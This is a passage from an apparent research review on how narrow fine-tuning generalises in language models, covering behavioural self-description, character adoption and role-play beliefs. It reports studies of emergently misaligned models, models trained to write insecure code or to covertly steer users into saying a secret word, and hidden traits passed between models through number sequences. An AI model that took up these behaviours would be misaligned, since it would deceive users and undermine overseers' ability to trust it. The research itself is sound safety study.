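Narrow training can shift a model's behavior, but not in the way a researcher expects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. If the models generalized from these answers to the kind of person who gives them, the first should have become more conservative and the second more liberal.

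Terry tested this with nine questions chosen in advance, each asking for a number from 0 to 9. Both models answered differently from the original model, but their answers shifted in similar ways and with no clear political direction. Both gave higher ratings for support of the constitutional right to bear arms, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both sometimes rated support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model almost always rated it at 9.

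The models may simply have learned to state strong opinions, which the original model usually avoided. They had also become less coherent. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third model on opinions with no regional meaning, such as favorite colors, would help separate these effects from any effect of sport.

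The result counts against the specific prediction, but it doesn't show that models can't infer a region or its politics from sports teams. No one has 99 favorite teams, so the data may not have suggested a person at all. Several Southern states are also on the coast, which may have blurred the contrast.

Researchers often fail to predict such side effects. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary training data but induce an unrelated behavior, and found 6,575 of them across eight behaviors. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behavior the data induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A frontier model was right in 86%. The search favored surprising datasets, so researchers may do better on typical ones.

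### From behavior to self-description

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behavior, then asked them to describe themselves. One dataset contained risky financial choices but never mentioned risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it tends to choose between lotteries. A model trained on insecure code could likewise state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), though neither model had been trained to describe itself.

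*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated the design on open models. It also included a game in which the model tries to make a user say a secret word without using the word itself. These are the shares of answers that correctly described the trained behavior:

| Trained behavior | Typical question | Adapters on all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
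| Risky choices | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Which word do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | The same | 68% | 56% |

The game is the most demanding case because the model has to avoid the secret word to play well. It therefore can't name the word merely by repeating what it learned to write.

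These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not report scores for the untrained models, and many of the questions offered only two answers. A further test provides a rough comparison. When the experimenters applied a vector that made a model describe its code as insecure to the questions about risk, only 10 to 11% of the answers were risk-seeking. When they applied the risk vector to the questions about code, 18 to 22% of the answers described the code as insecure. So the vectors did not just make the model report any fault that a question suggested.

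A model's self-description can also change as its behavior changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made GPT-4.1 models misaligned and then trained the misalignment away. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful while misaligned than before or afterwards. But self-description has limits, since Wang and colleagues' model could not correctly report that its risk-taking had a trigger.

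A model may be able to describe itself correctly without looking inward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that the result on risky choices requires privileged access, meaning that the model uses information about its own internal states that an outside observer lacks. The fixed-vector explanation suggests a simpler mechanism, in which training pushes the model's activations toward "risky". This could make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, without the model having to examine its choices to describe them. One way to test this would be to ask the model about other people's attitudes to risk, since a general push toward the word should change those answers too.

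Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison for models' behavior in nine evaluations. Models' direct predictions of their own behavior hardly correlated with what they did (r = 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. Seemingly accurate self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge about AI assistants.

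That explanation doesn't fit a model that has just learned an unusual habit, since assistants in general don't write insecure code on purpose. In earlier work that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites, models also predicted their own behavior better than other models could predict it, even when the other models had trained on records of that behavior. The tasks differed, so both findings may be right.

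### Latent fact, familiar character or association

The experiments in this section have three possible explanations. A model may infer a latent fact, such as its own preference for risk, and use that fact in its answers. It may shift toward a character learned in earlier training and pick up that character's other traits. Or training may only strengthen associations between words or ideas. These explanations can overlap. In the Hitler experiment, working out whom the facts describe and selecting a character may be the same step.

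Arbitrary numbers provide the best evidence for a latent fact. In *Self-Interpretability*, models reported randomly generated preference weights with moderate accuracy. No familiar character has these preferences, and ordinary word associations would not supply them.

Some evidence suggests that character matters more than wrong content in producing misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on an evil character's answers to everyday questions with models trained on incorrect advice. The models trained on the evil character showed far more malicious intent on other subjects and kept almost all of their accuracy on a general knowledge test. Those trained on incorrect advice showed almost no malicious intent and lost accuracy. The comparison is not decisive, because the evil answers demonstrated the same malice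 that the judge model scored, while the judge's instructions excluded answers that were merely wrong.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default character influences all the others it can play, so a behavior learned in that character spreads widely. They trained 120 models, covering four dispositions, 15 system prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured the distance between the model's activations under each system prompt and its activations with no system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the learned behavior was confined to its training prompt (correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B).

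They also directly changed how far the prompted character was from the default. Under a prompt for a playful character, they first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text as it would without the prompt, then trained it to flatter users. The gap in flattery between the training prompt and other prompts was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. When they instead matched the playful character to various other characters, which brought it only partway toward the default, the gap was 11 to 14 points. The effect on mentions of goblins was much smaller, so closeness to the default character isn't the only factor.

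Models can also pick up traits from characters in the stories they are trained on. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which one person helps another with a task. In some, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although the helper never mentioned it and gave good advice. After training on these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories that suggested the opposite preference and 43% after neutral ones.

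In another of the paper's experiments, the training stories showed helpful characters who began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters who talked about crows instead. After training on these stories, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference. No character from earlier training has such a habit, so selecting a familiar character can't fully explain the result. The model must have attached a new trait to a familiar kind of person.

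An association between a polite tone and bees might also produce this result, because the assistant's own polite replies are part of the conversation. Another version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Its characters differed only in their university, which appeared on objects such as mugs and diplomas. In ordinary chats unrelated to universities, GPT-4.1 showed the habit of the elite-university characters 49.6% of the time and the habit of the other characters 21.7% of the time. The model apparently already represented the assistant as more like the elite-university characters.

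Association remains a possible explanation. Ye and colleagues note that models can pass hidden traits to other models through plain sequences of numbers, which describe no character and imply no fact that a reader could find.

Even when a model clearly adopts a character, it may not accept what that character believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as figures such as Darwin. They put a false claim that the figure would have believed into the model's mouth, challenged it, and separately tested whether the model would reason from the claim. They also used a linear classifier to measure how far training moved false claims on a scale from 0, for typical false statements, to 1, for typical true ones. For comparison, they ran similar tests on a version with emergent misalignment, using false claims that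 suited a misaligned model, such as denials of historical atrocities:

| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Shift toward "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Longer character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Harmful medical advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The model trained on 300 answers gave the right identity 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character. The longer method, which trained the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on reflections in the character's voice, made it hold those beliefs much more firmly. So a character can be a shallow role or something closer to a change of belief, depending on the training. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because the claims differed. The classifier may also detect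 how plausible a claim seems to the model rather than whether the model treats it as true.

The same tests could help explain the bird-name result. If the model treated the nineteenth century as the present, it should defend that date when challenged and use it to calculate, for example, how old someone born in 1850 would be. If it had only adopted a nineteenth-century writing style, it should give up the date as readily as the model playing Darwin gave up his mistakes.
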